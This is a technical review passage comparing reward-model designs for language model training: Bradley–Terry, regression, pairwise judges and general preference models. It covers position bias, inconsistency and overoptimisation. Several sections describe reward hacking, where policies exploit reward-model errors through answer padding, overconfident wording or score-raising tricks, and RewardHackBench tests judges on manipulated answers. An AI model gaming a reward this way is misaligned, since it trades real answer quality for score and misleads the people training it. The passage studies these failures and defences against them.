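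These results conflict with DeepSeek's on checkable tasks, possibly because of the base model. A generative judge has to work through a problem in writing to find the error, so it benefits more than a scalar model from a base that reasons well. Gemma 2, which dates from mid-2024, may not reason well enough. The J1 judge built on Llama 3.3 70B reached 72.9% on the correctness part of PPE, so generative judges are not weak at such tasks in general.

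DeepSeek's results also show how much training data matters. Liu and colleagues list the published scores of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model built on the same Gemma 2 base but trained on different data. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, 12.4 points above DeepSeek's own Bradley–Terry model, but 56.6% on both parts of PPE, more than 10 points below that model on each. No two of the five designs in the table differ that much on RewardBench or on PPE's human preferences.

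### Why leaderboards do not settle the question

A leaderboard ranks finished models that differ in size, training data and design, so a high rank doesn't show which of these was responsible. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026), for example, tests existing models on long research reports and finds that generative models beat sequence classifiers, the group to which most Bradley–Terry models belong. The study attributes this to the generative models' detailed reasoning, but also notes that the classifiers, which do well on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, had no specialised training on research reports. Such training might close some of the gap.

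Even the best generative models had trouble ranking several reports. Ranking was harder than picking the best report, especially as the number of reports grew. With four reports, the leading commercial models barely reached a passing score. Some of this difficulty is inherent, since four reports have 24 possible orders but only four possible winners. The study also attributes some of it to input length, because a judge comparing four reports has to read them all at once. A scalar model avoids that problem by reading one report at a time.

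Test procedures differ as well. On RewardBench 2, a scalar model scores the four answers separately and the highest score wins. *Beyond Rubrics* shows its judges all four answers in random order, asks for the best one and averages three runs. It leaves out the Ties subset and sets aside 500 other questions for developing its instructions, so its test covers 1,263 of the 1,865 questions. Jia and colleagues' pairwise rubric judge reached 90.7% on the same benchmark, about 20 points above the best 8-billion-parameter hybrid. The two systems differ in model and training as well as in how they judge, so the gap does not show how much pairwise judging contributes.

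### Does training on pairs help?

A reward model that scores one answer at a time can learn from choices between two answers, as a Bradley–Terry model does, or from a rating of each answer. Learning from ratings is called regression, because the model is trained to predict the number the annotator gave.

Until 2024, no public dataset allowed a fair comparison of Bradley–Terry and regression reward models, because the first need preference labels and the second need ratings. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preference labels and written reasons to pairs of answers that annotators had already rated, then compared the two methods on matched data for the first time. A model that combined both methods, built on Llama 3.1 70B, scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models at the start of October 2024. This result suggests that ratings and preferences are worth using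 together, but it doesn't show that either is better alone.

### Why Bradley–Terry is sufficient but not necessary

It is not obvious that the Bradley–Terry formula should work for reward models, because a typical preference dataset has too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, first version) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Chatbot Arena scored 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in one comparison, so $N$ answers provide only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each answer takes on the order of $N\log N$.

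A reward model avoids this problem because it computes each score from features of the prompt and answer instead of estimating each score separately. A comparison between two answers therefore also affects the scores of others with similar features. This is why Sun and colleagues can prove that neural Bradley–Terry models converge, although the guarantee is weakest for very unequal pairs. A preference of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and one of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9, so a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the gap. For this reason, they recommend comparing answers of fairly similar quality.

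Picking the best answer requires only the right order, so one alternative splits each pair and labels the chosen answer "won" and the rejected answer "lost". An ordinary classifier then takes each answer on its own and predicts whether it won, and its log-odds serve as the reward. In effect, the classifier estimates how often an answer would beat a typical competing answer.

Any standard classification method, including decision trees, can be trained to predict whether an answer won its comparison, but this discards information about the answer it was compared with. If a mediocre answer beat a terrible one, the classifier learns only that the mediocre answer won. Even so, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 training runs that varied the language model, the amount of data and the share of wrong labels. Those runs trained small models on fixed representations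 of the answers, so the result may not carry over to reward models in which the whole network is trained.

Sun and colleagues also question the usual practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt. Annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and the true score gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero. They then pick the better answer 67% of the time if the standard deviation of the gaps is 1, and 78% of the time if it is 2. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so comparing across prompts should give more accurate labels. Their proof assumes that, for the same gap, annotators can compare a poem with a piece of code as reliably as they can compare two poems, which seems optimistic.

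### When comparing answers removes a bias

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when a developer who already has a numerical rating for every answer should train on the differences between ratings instead. They assume that each rating has three parts:

$$r(x,y)=f(x,y)+b(x)+\text{noise}.$$

Here $f$ is the part the reward model can learn, and $b$ shifts every answer to a prompt equally, for example because annotators are stricter on some topics. The shift doesn't change which answer is best.

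Ordinary regression fits each rating directly. The alternative, which Lee and colleagues call value difference regression, minimises

$$\sum_{j<k}\Big(\big[\hat f(x,y_j)-\hat f(x,y_k)\big]-\big[r_j-r_k\big]\Big)^2$$

over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Since $b(x)$ is in both $r_j$ and $r_k$, it cancels. Using every pair gives the same result as subtracting each prompt's average from its ratings and predictions and then running an ordinary regression, so the method costs little extra.

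The benefit is easy to see in an invented example where the model's only feature is answer length:

| Prompt | Length of answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 100 words | 8 |
| Easy question | 200 words | 9 |
| Hard question | 500 words | 4 |
| Hard question | 600 words | 5 |

For both prompts, the longer answer is rated one point higher. But the hard question has longer answers and lower ratings overall. Regression on the ratings therefore gives a drop of 0.88 points per 100 extra words, and the model scores the worse answer higher both times. Regression on the differences gives the correct result, a gain of one point per 100 extra words.

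Lee and colleagues prove that this holds more generally when the model is selected from a finite set of candidate functions. The error guarantee for ordinary regression includes a term, caused by the prompt-level shift, that remains even with more data. The guarantee for regression on differences has no such term. They also construct a case in which ordinary regression keeps selecting worse answers, while regression on differences almost always selects the best.

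For models that score answers with a weighted sum of features, neither method is always better. Taking differences also discards information when $b$ is small, because the model can no longer learn by comparing ratings across prompts. This matters most when the answers to each prompt are very alike. In one simulation, only one feature affected quality, and each prompt had eight answers. When each answer had a 2% chance of differing from the prompt's usual type on that feature, all eight answers matched on it for 85% of prompts, so differences within those prompts carried no information about quality. With no prompt-level shift, ordinary regression chose better answers in every run where any prompt's answers differed on the feature, but regression on differences overtook it as the shift grew.

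Lee and colleagues then tested both methods on language model answers. They collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, with 1,000 answers to each from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and rated the answers with three existing reward models. They used each method to train linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, then used the scorers to choose answers to the other 200. They measured regret, the average reward lost by not choosing the best answer. With 64 or more rated answers per training prompt, regression on differences had significantly lower regret than the other method for all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower.

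Few developers have 64 rated answers per prompt, and a typical preference dataset has two. The experiment therefore supports training on differences mainly when an automatic judge can rate many answers per prompt. The ratings came from reward models, two of them from the Skywork series, so the size of the prompt-level shift in human ratings remains unknown.

The theorems cover squared differences between ratings, and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley–Terry loss to future work. The same cancellation occurs in a Bradley–Terry model, which also uses only score differences. It is less clear whether as much information is lost when annotators give only a winner. Sun and colleagues' comparisons across prompts warrant caution because the shift no longer cancels if annotators are stricter on some topics. The reward model can then learn the topic instead of the quality of the answer.

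## When do order, length or wording change the verdict?

The order of two answers can change the verdict only if the judge takes both as input together. Length, style and wording can distort the verdicts of any kind of reward model. Researchers test for these faults by taking a fixed set of answers, swapping their order or altering their text, and checking whether the judge's preference changes. Because no policy is being trained, these tests measure the judge's errors before a policy has learned to exploit them.

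### Swapping the answers

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour an answer because of where that answer appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues, who built Rubric-ARM, tested five pairwise judges for position bias on six test sets. They ran each judge with the answers in the dataset's original order, with every pair swapped, and with a random order for each pair. The largest effect was on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The last column gives the gap between a judge's best and worst accuracy across the three settings, averaged over all six test sets.

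| Judge | PPE-IFEval, one order | PPE-IFEval, other order | PPE-IFEval, random order | Average gap, six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1 7B, from a DeepSeek model | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1 7B, from a Qwen model | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM, trained only by imitation | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.5 points |
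| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B, a judge that writes out its reasoning before choosing, is right on about 76% of pairs in one order and 29.6% in the other. The mean is 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Its verdict must have changed with the order on at least 46% of pairs, and it can have been right in both orders on at most 29.6%. If the better answer always had the same position within each order, RRM-7B favored one position, choosing it 76% of the time when it held the better answer and 70% of the time when it held the worse one.

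Weak judgement alone does not produce this much bias. Both RM-R1 judges were also close to guessing on PPE-IFEval, but order changed their accuracy by less than 5 points. Order affected them more on other tests. On InfoBench, which also tests instruction following, the Qwen version scored 81.8% in one order and 69.9% in the other. Rubric-ARM's gap between the two orders never exceeded 1.8 points. On the 358 Chat prompts in RewardBench, the gap was 1.5 points, or about five prompts. Two runs in the same order might differ by as much, because the judge samples its words at random.

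Accuracy can hide position bias. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% both before and after every pair is swapped. Counting how often the judge's preference between two answers changes after a swap avoids this problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a measure based on this count. The count also includes preferences that change at random, so a tester would need to repeat some pairs in the same order to see how much of the inconsistency comes from order.

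Scalar reward models and general preference models (GPMs) cannot have position bias, because they process each answer separately and swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the result. BTPO and IRPM cannot have it either, because they write about one answer at a time. DeepSeek-GRM can have it, because it reads all the answers before scoring each one.

The order in which a prompt lists criteria or possible scores can still affect a judge that reads a single answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in judges that use rubrics.

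### Judging both orders

The simplest remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. Suppose that without any bias a judge would give answer A a 62% chance of beating B, which is a log-odds of 0.5. Listing A first adds 2 to its log-odds, and listing it second subtracts 2. The judge then gives A a 92% chance in one order and 18% in the other. The average is 55%, which still favours A but understates the preference. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the original 62% exactly, if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

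A judge that outputs only a winner loses more information. In this example, it would usually pick A in one order and B in the other, making the pair a draw. Xu and colleagues use Rubric-ARM this way when they train a policy with reinforcement learning. An answer scores 1 if it beats a reference answer in both orders, 0.5 if the verdicts disagree, and 0 if it loses in both. When they collect preference pairs for direct preference optimisation, they discard any pair on which the verdicts disagree. With a judge like RRM-7B, that rule would discard at least 46% of the PPE-IFEval pairs, and the remaining pairs would probably be the easier ones.

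In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to compare counselling dialogues of 40 to 50 turns that 12 language models held with simulated clients. They had it judge every pair in both orders but still concluded that the results were unreliable. The dialogue in the first position won 56.8% of the comparisons, the one in the second position won 37.5%, and the rest were ties.

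These figures show that the judge was inconsistent. If it had always picked the same counsellor in both orders, the two positions would have won equally often, so at least 19% of the comparisons must have depended on order. Those comparisons are weak evidence of which counsellor was better. The figures do not show that swapping failed, because swapping is not meant to change how often the judge picks the favoured position. It gives each counsellor that position equally often, so the advantage largely cancels in the totals.

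Chen and colleagues reduce the bias within each judgement by cutting the dialogues into stages and alternating which dialogue comes first: stage 1 of A, stage 1 of B, stage 2 of B, stage 2 of A, and so on. The two positions then won 47.4% and 46.0% of the comparisons. This is promising for long dialogues, but nearly equal shares alone do not prove that the verdicts improved, since random verdicts would produce them too. The method is also hard to apply to short answers that have no stages.

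### Random order, explicit criteria and consistency training

Showing each pair once, in a random order, takes no extra computation and turns order bias into noise over many comparisons. No answer has a systematic advantage, but each verdict still depends on order as much as before. RRM-7B scored 51.0% in random order, close to the mean of its scores in the two fixed orders.

Developers can also randomise the order while training the judge, so that position does not predict the winner. Xu and colleagues did this for Rubric-ARM and credit it with greatly reducing position bias. They did not train a version without randomisation, so we can't confirm this from the table. Rubric-RM, which had no reinforcement learning, was already much steadier than RRM-7B. The explicit rubric, the base model or the training data could explain much of the difference.

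Evidence from image judges suggests that how well a rubric reduces order bias depends on how it is produced. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* measured how much judges' preferences differed between the two presentation orders. Without a rubric, the gap was 30.2 to 34.6 points, and it was similar for models of different sizes. Rubrics that a model wrote without examples reduced it only to 27.8 to 31.6 points, while human-guided rubrics reduced it to 8.9 to 10.3. Asking a judge to state its criteria first therefore seems to be a weak remedy for order bias.

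*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a pairwise judge without human labels by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. The judge evaluates each pair eight times. A vote for the second answer counts as +1 and a vote for the first as −1. The method adds the average vote to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. For example, if five of the eight judgements favour the first answer, the average vote is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the total is +0.25 and the second answer becomes the winner. Judgements that match the label earn a reward, with a small bonus for those whose written critiques are most similar to the others.

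The table shows accuracy for judges built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the last two columns, a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. Random guessing scores 25% on that measure, and always picking the first answer scores zero.

| Judge | RewardBench, usual test | RewardBench, both orders | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 50.0% |
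| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |

Averaged over the last two columns, the scores are 59.9%, 61.3% and 65.2%. ConsistRM and ordinary reinforcement learning are almost level on the usual RewardBench test, so most of ConsistRM's advantage on that benchmark comes from verdicts that stay the same when the two responses are swapped. But its accuracy still falls by 6.1 points when it must be right in both orders, compared with 8.9 for the untrained judge.

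It is unclear why the method reduces the effect of order, because its reward doesn't depend on comparing verdicts across the two orders. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training labels. Another possibility is that training strengthens the judge's preferences, so fewer pairs are close enough for the verdict to depend on order.

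### Cycles and contradictions

Judges can also be inconsistent, and *TrustJudge* (2025) measures two ways this happens. In the first, a judge's scores conflict with its direct comparisons, for example when it scores A above B but picks B over A. In the second, its comparisons don't fit any ranking, such as when they form a preference cycle. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the first occurred in about 23% of cases and the second in about 15%.

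The second figure includes some patterns that involve ties, as well as true cycles. For example, it counts a violation if a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. A judge with perfectly consistent scores can produce this pattern. Suppose A, B and C score 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0, and the judge declares a tie whenever the gap is below 0.5. It then ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C.

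The rate of cycles also depends on how many answers are in each set. If a judge picked every winner at random, without ties, 25% of sets of three answers would contain a cycle, as would 62.5% of sets of four and 88% of sets of five. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* instead counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. A single cycle of three answers scores 1 on this measure, because changing any one verdict removes it.

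Position bias alone can create cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer produces a cycle if it sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. If the last pair appears as A–C, the same judge ranks A over B over C. A cycle in an AI judge's verdicts is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences, in the judge or in people, unless the tester has checked each pair in both orders.

Cycles can be rare in practice. In *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged videos of robots at work and answers to questions about the videos. Its comparisons formed cycles in fewer than 1% of groups. Groups had at most three items, which limits how many cycles can form, but random verdicts on groups of three would still have produced far more.

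Conflicts between scores and comparisons were much more common in the same data. In 20.15% of the training pairs, the item with the higher score lost the direct comparison. To reduce these conflicts, TrustJudge uses the judge's probabilities instead of its single most likely output. If a judge gives a 60% chance to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the score becomes 4.4. For comparisons, it combines the probabilities from both orders. In TrustJudge's own tests, this reduced score conflicts from about 23% to 15% and ranking violations from about 15% to 4%. On the robot data, however, the conflict rate stayed about the same, at 20.46%. One possible reason is that fractional scores break ties. Two items that both score 4 cannot conflict with a comparison under Wang and colleagues' definition, but they can if their scores become 4.1 and 3.9.

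Wang and colleagues remove the conflicts by changing the scores to fit the comparisons. Suppose the comparisons rank four items from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The method replaces the 3 and the 2 with their average, 2.5, and rounds both up to 3, so the scores become 1, 3, 3 and 5 and no longer contradict the ranking. A model trained on the corrected data gave scores that agreed with its comparisons 71.9% of the time in new tests, compared with 57.3% for an earlier model of the same size trained only to give scores. The correction assumes that the comparisons are right. Wang and colleagues found that the comparisons matched human rankings better than the scores did, but any position bias in the comparisons would pass into the scores.

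### What misleads a scalar model

A scalar model ranks two answers the same way whichever comes first, but that ranking can still be wrong. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests eight scalar models on RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a manipulated one. For the 784 professional pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance, two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench.

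The table shows how often each model gave the good answer a higher score on the 967 test pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Size (parameters) | All pairs | Fake or unsupported authority | Answer to a different request | Hedges stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% | 89.9% | 52.2% | 74.3% |
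| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.1% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% | 78.3% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% | 83.8% | 47.3% | 57.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.8% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% | 72.2% | 92.0% | 62.9% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% | 83.8% | 66.8% | 77.1% |

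Stripping hedges removes caveats that a careful answer needs, such as by changing "this clause is probably unenforceable in most states" to "this clause is unenforceable". GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the careful version in only 15 of 70 pairs, so it systematically rewarded overconfidence. The same model was good at detecting answers to the wrong request, which RM-Mistral and several others could barely do. Average scores hide these differences. Larger models were not reliably safer.

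Length does not explain the failures on the professional pairs, where the manipulated answers were on average only 1% longer. Length and formatting do cause errors on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the correct answer has a plainer style than the wrong one, which may be longer or more heavily formatted. Seven of the eight models chose the correct answer in only 16.5% to 32.6% of the chat pairs.

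Minor rewording can also change a reward score substantially, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. They suggest that this happens partly because even slightly reworded text is probably new to the model.

Because a scalar model's last step is a weighted sum, developers can correct some of these errors without retraining. Liu, Bo and colleagues take pairs on which the model preferred the manipulated answer and average the differences between the two answers' internal representations. This average gives a direction, which they remove from the weights. Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and a manipulated answer's representation differs from the good one's by (2, −1). The manipulated answer scores 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2 points higher. If the direction is (1, 0), removing it leaves weights of (0, 4), and the manipulated answer scores 4 points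 lower.

The correction raised the models' average accuracy on the targeted kinds of manipulation from 62% to 86%, while fine-tuning on the same examples raised it to 70%. On other kinds, accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points. The correction therefore works mainly on the manipulations it targets, and developers need examples of a manipulation before they can remove its direction. Removing only a general style direction, estimated from long and short answers, did not help on average, so a simple correction for length or polish would probably miss most of these errors.

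### Is a pairwise judge easier to distract?

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language model judges change their preferences when answers are given features that appeal to a judge without making the answer better. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared answers in pairs, and in 9% when they scored each answer separately.

This result may not carry over to trained reward models. The judges were language models prompted to evaluate answers, and such judges often give coarse scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test. Suppose a judge's underlying ratings of two answers are 7.3 and 7.0, and a distracting feature adds 0.4 to the second. A pairwise judge may switch to the second answer, while whole-number scores would stay at 7 for both. Separate scores could therefore seem robust partly because they fail to distinguish similar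 answers. A Bradley–Terry reward model does not round its scores, so the same 0.4 increase would flip its verdict.

Trained pairwise judges may also resist distraction better than prompted ones, because their training data can include polished answers that are wrong. Song and colleagues' pairwise generative judge beat their Bradley–Terry model on average across two benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge ignores style. So reading both answers does not seem to make a trained judge worse at ignoring style.

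Liu, Bo and colleagues did not test pairwise judges on RewardHackBench. A rough comparison is possible because its 419 general pairs make up most of RewardBench's Chat Hard category, on which Xu and colleagues tested their judges. The eight scalar models chose the good answer in 58% to 89% of those 419 pairs, while the five pairwise judges scored 67% to 80% on the full category. The best and worst results both come from scalar models, which suggests that training matters more here than whether a model reads one answer or two. A fair test would train both kinds from the same base model on the same preferences, then give them the same manipulated answers in both orders.

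## Which kind of model withstands training against it?

No kind of reward model reliably withstands training against it. Training pushes a policy toward answers that score highly, so it exposes a reward model's errors far more often than a benchmark does. Policies trained against a general preference model (GPM) have exploited these errors at least as much as policies trained against a Bradley–Terry model. The best reported result comes from a method that keeps a GPM's dimensions separate during training, but several separate scalar rewards might work just as well.

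### How a rising reward can hide falling quality

Overoptimisation happens when a policy's measured reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described the pattern in 2022, using a "gold" model to stand in for human judgement. According to Umer and colleagues' summary of the results, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Where it peaked depended on the size of the reward model, the strength of the KL penalty and the amount of preference data.

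An invented example shows how an accurate reward model can produce this curve. Suppose 99% of a policy's answers have quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% contain a trick that makes them worthless but raises their score to about 2. The reward model picks the better answer in 98% of random pairs. If a developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the output moves away from the original policy by a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

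| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Quality peaks at about ten samples, but the score doesn't show the decline that follows. Reinforcement learning can go further, because the policy can learn to use the trick every time. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't depend on whether the reward comes from better answers or from the trick.

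### Policies trained against GPMs

When Zhang and colleagues compared General Preference Optimization (GPO) with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), they ran each method for three rounds against four reward models, a GPM and a Bradley–Terry model in each of two sizes. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-turbo. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for length. After the third round, the results were:

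| Method and size of reward model | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Average length, Bradley–Terry | Average length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 1,948 | 2,385 |
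| GPO, 8B | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 1,969 | 3,249 |

Training with the GPM raised the raw win rate in all four settings, by 2.8 points on average, and lowered the length-controlled win rate in all four, by 3.2 points. Zhang and colleagues highlight the raw win rates, but the policies trained with a GPM seem to lead on that measure because their answers are longer.

The GPM's disadvantage appeared during training. After the first round, it had the higher length-controlled win rate in two of the four settings, but after the second it was behind in all four. With GPO and the 8-billion-parameter GPM, the average answer length rose from 2,115 to 3,249 in the third round, while both win rates fell. The matching Bradley–Terry policy also got worse in that round, though its answers were barely longer.

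The toy example in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* suggests that a GPM may be easier to exploit because it has more to learn from the same data. But the example compares only upper limits on error, so a GPM could have larger errors for a policy to exploit, but the example doesn't show that it does.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a second set of policies trained with SPPO, including some trained against its hybrid of a scalar reward and a GPM. In the table, Arena-Hard is a win rate on difficult prompts, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10 for two-turn conversations.

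| Reward model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.13% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 40.08% | 40.9% | 8.08 |
| GPM, 2B | 40.25% | 42.1% | 7.70 |
| Hybrid, 2B | 43.00% | 43.6% | 8.11 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 40.56% | 43.7% | 7.99 |
| GPM, 8B | 41.14% | 41.2% | 7.55 |
| Hybrid, 8B | 40.62% | 44.6% | 8.21 |

Here the GPM beat Bradley–Terry by less than a point on AlpacaEval, and each scored higher in one of the two Arena-Hard comparisons. On MT-Bench, both GPM-trained policies scored below the policy they started from. The hybrid scored above Bradley–Terry in all six comparisons, though two of the margins are tiny.

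The same paper also tests a schedule that changes the balance between the hybrid's two terms. In round $t$, the score is

$$s_t=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_{\text{ranking}}+\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_{\text{cycles}}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the cyclic term has weight 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With $\lambda=-1$, training starts from the cyclic term alone. For the 8-billion-parameter hybrid, the length-controlled win rate was 41.90% at $\lambda=1$, 40.62% with no schedule and 38.66% at $\lambda=-1$. The differences are small, but they suggest that the scalar part of the hybrid provides most of the useful signal.

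### A separate advantage for each dimension

Umer and colleagues argue that adding up a GPM's scores discards information that could prevent overoptimisation. Their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), which appeared in May 2026, uses a GPM that represents each answer with six numbers, arranged in three pairs. Each pair is one dimension and gives its own preference score $s_l$.

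The policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and GPRL computes

$$\hat s_l^{(i)}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_l(y_i,y_j),\qquad \hat A_l^{(i)}=\frac{\hat s_l^{(i)}-\text{mean}_l}{\text{std}_l},\qquad \hat A^{(i)}=\sum_l\lambda_l\,\hat A_l^{(i)}.$$

The first formula gives the answer's average score against the rest of the group on dimension $l$. The second rescales that average within the dimension, and the third adds up the results. The policy then gets an ordinary GRPO update. The weights $\lambda_l$ could come from the GPM's prompt-dependent gate, but Umer and colleagues set them all to 1 in their experiments.

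Suppose dimension 1 has come to track length, and the policy writes three answers:

| Answer | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Advantage if scores are added first | Advantage if each dimension is rescaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.93 | −1.22 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.46 | +2.45 |
| Terse | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.22 |

If the scores are added first, the padded answer wins because dimension 1 has the largest spread. Rescaling each dimension separately gives all three the same influence, and the balanced answer wins. But a difference of 0.05 then counts as much as a difference of 0.30, even if the smaller one is only noise.

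GPRL also monitors training for signs that one dimension is taking over. Let $\alpha_l$ be dimension $l$'s share of the total variance in the average scores before rescaling. The drift measure compares the current shares with those at the start:

$$D(t)=\sum_l\alpha_l^{(t)}\log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

If the shares start at a third each and shift to 70%, 15% and 15%, the drift is 0.28. That is above the threshold of 0.20, so a controller multiplies the first dimension's weight by 0.56 and the other two by 1.22, and increases the KL penalty by half. It repeats this while the drift stays above the threshold, then gradually restores the original settings.

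The drift measure may have a blind spot, because it uses differences between answers in the same group. A policy that has just begun to pad some answers will produce large differences in length. Once it pads every answer, those differences shrink, and so does the length dimension's share of the variance. If this pushed the drift over the threshold, the controller would give length more weight.

### What accounts for GPRL's results?

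After three passes through the training prompts, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry model. Both reward models had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. GPRL's answers were shorter. GPRL also led on MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69) and on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests (37.98 against 35.41). On Arena-Hard v2, GPRL scored 1.3% and GRPO 0.8%, a difference of two or three prompts.

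Versions with parts removed help to explain the lead:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| GPM with one dimension | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| Three dimensions, rescaled together, with controller | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| Three dimensions, rescaled separately, no controller | 52.84% | 1,742 |
| Full GPRL | 56.51% | 1,600 |

Even a one-dimensional GPM can represent a preference cycle, but it scored only 2.3 points higher than Bradley–Terry. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, the two scored almost the same, at 39.92% and 39.87%. The ability to represent cycles therefore seems to contribute little.

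Most of the gain came from having several dimensions. The one-dimensional version never triggers the controller, because its only dimension always has all the variance. The fairest comparison is therefore between it and the three-dimensional version without a controller, which scored 8.6 points higher.

That version still overoptimised when training continued. The table shows the length-controlled win rate after each pass through the prompts:

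| Reward model | Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM, 2B | Off | 45.39% | 48.62% | 47.13% | 43.85% | 39.27% |
| GPM, 2B | On | 45.62% | 48.93% | 51.08% | 50.81% | 50.18% |
| GPM, 8B | Off | 49.74% | 55.92% | 52.84% | 51.46% | 47.82% |
| GPM, 8B | On | 49.83% | 53.96% | 56.51% | 56.84% | 56.47% |

By the fifth pass, the controller had added 8.7 points with the larger GPM and 10.9 with the smaller one. These effects are large, but some other figures are hard to reconcile with the explanation. With the larger GPM and no controller, drift was only 0.11 at the end of the third pass, well below the 0.20 that triggers the controller, yet the run with the controller was already 3.7 points ahead.

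After three passes, training with a controller at a threshold of 0.40 also gave a score 2.8 points higher than training without one. Without a controller, drift was still only 0.27 at the end of the fifth pass, so it should rarely have crossed that threshold. Drift may have spiked during training and fallen back. If it didn't, the gap may be due to chance, since each figure seems to come from a single run and two runs with the same settings may differ by several points.

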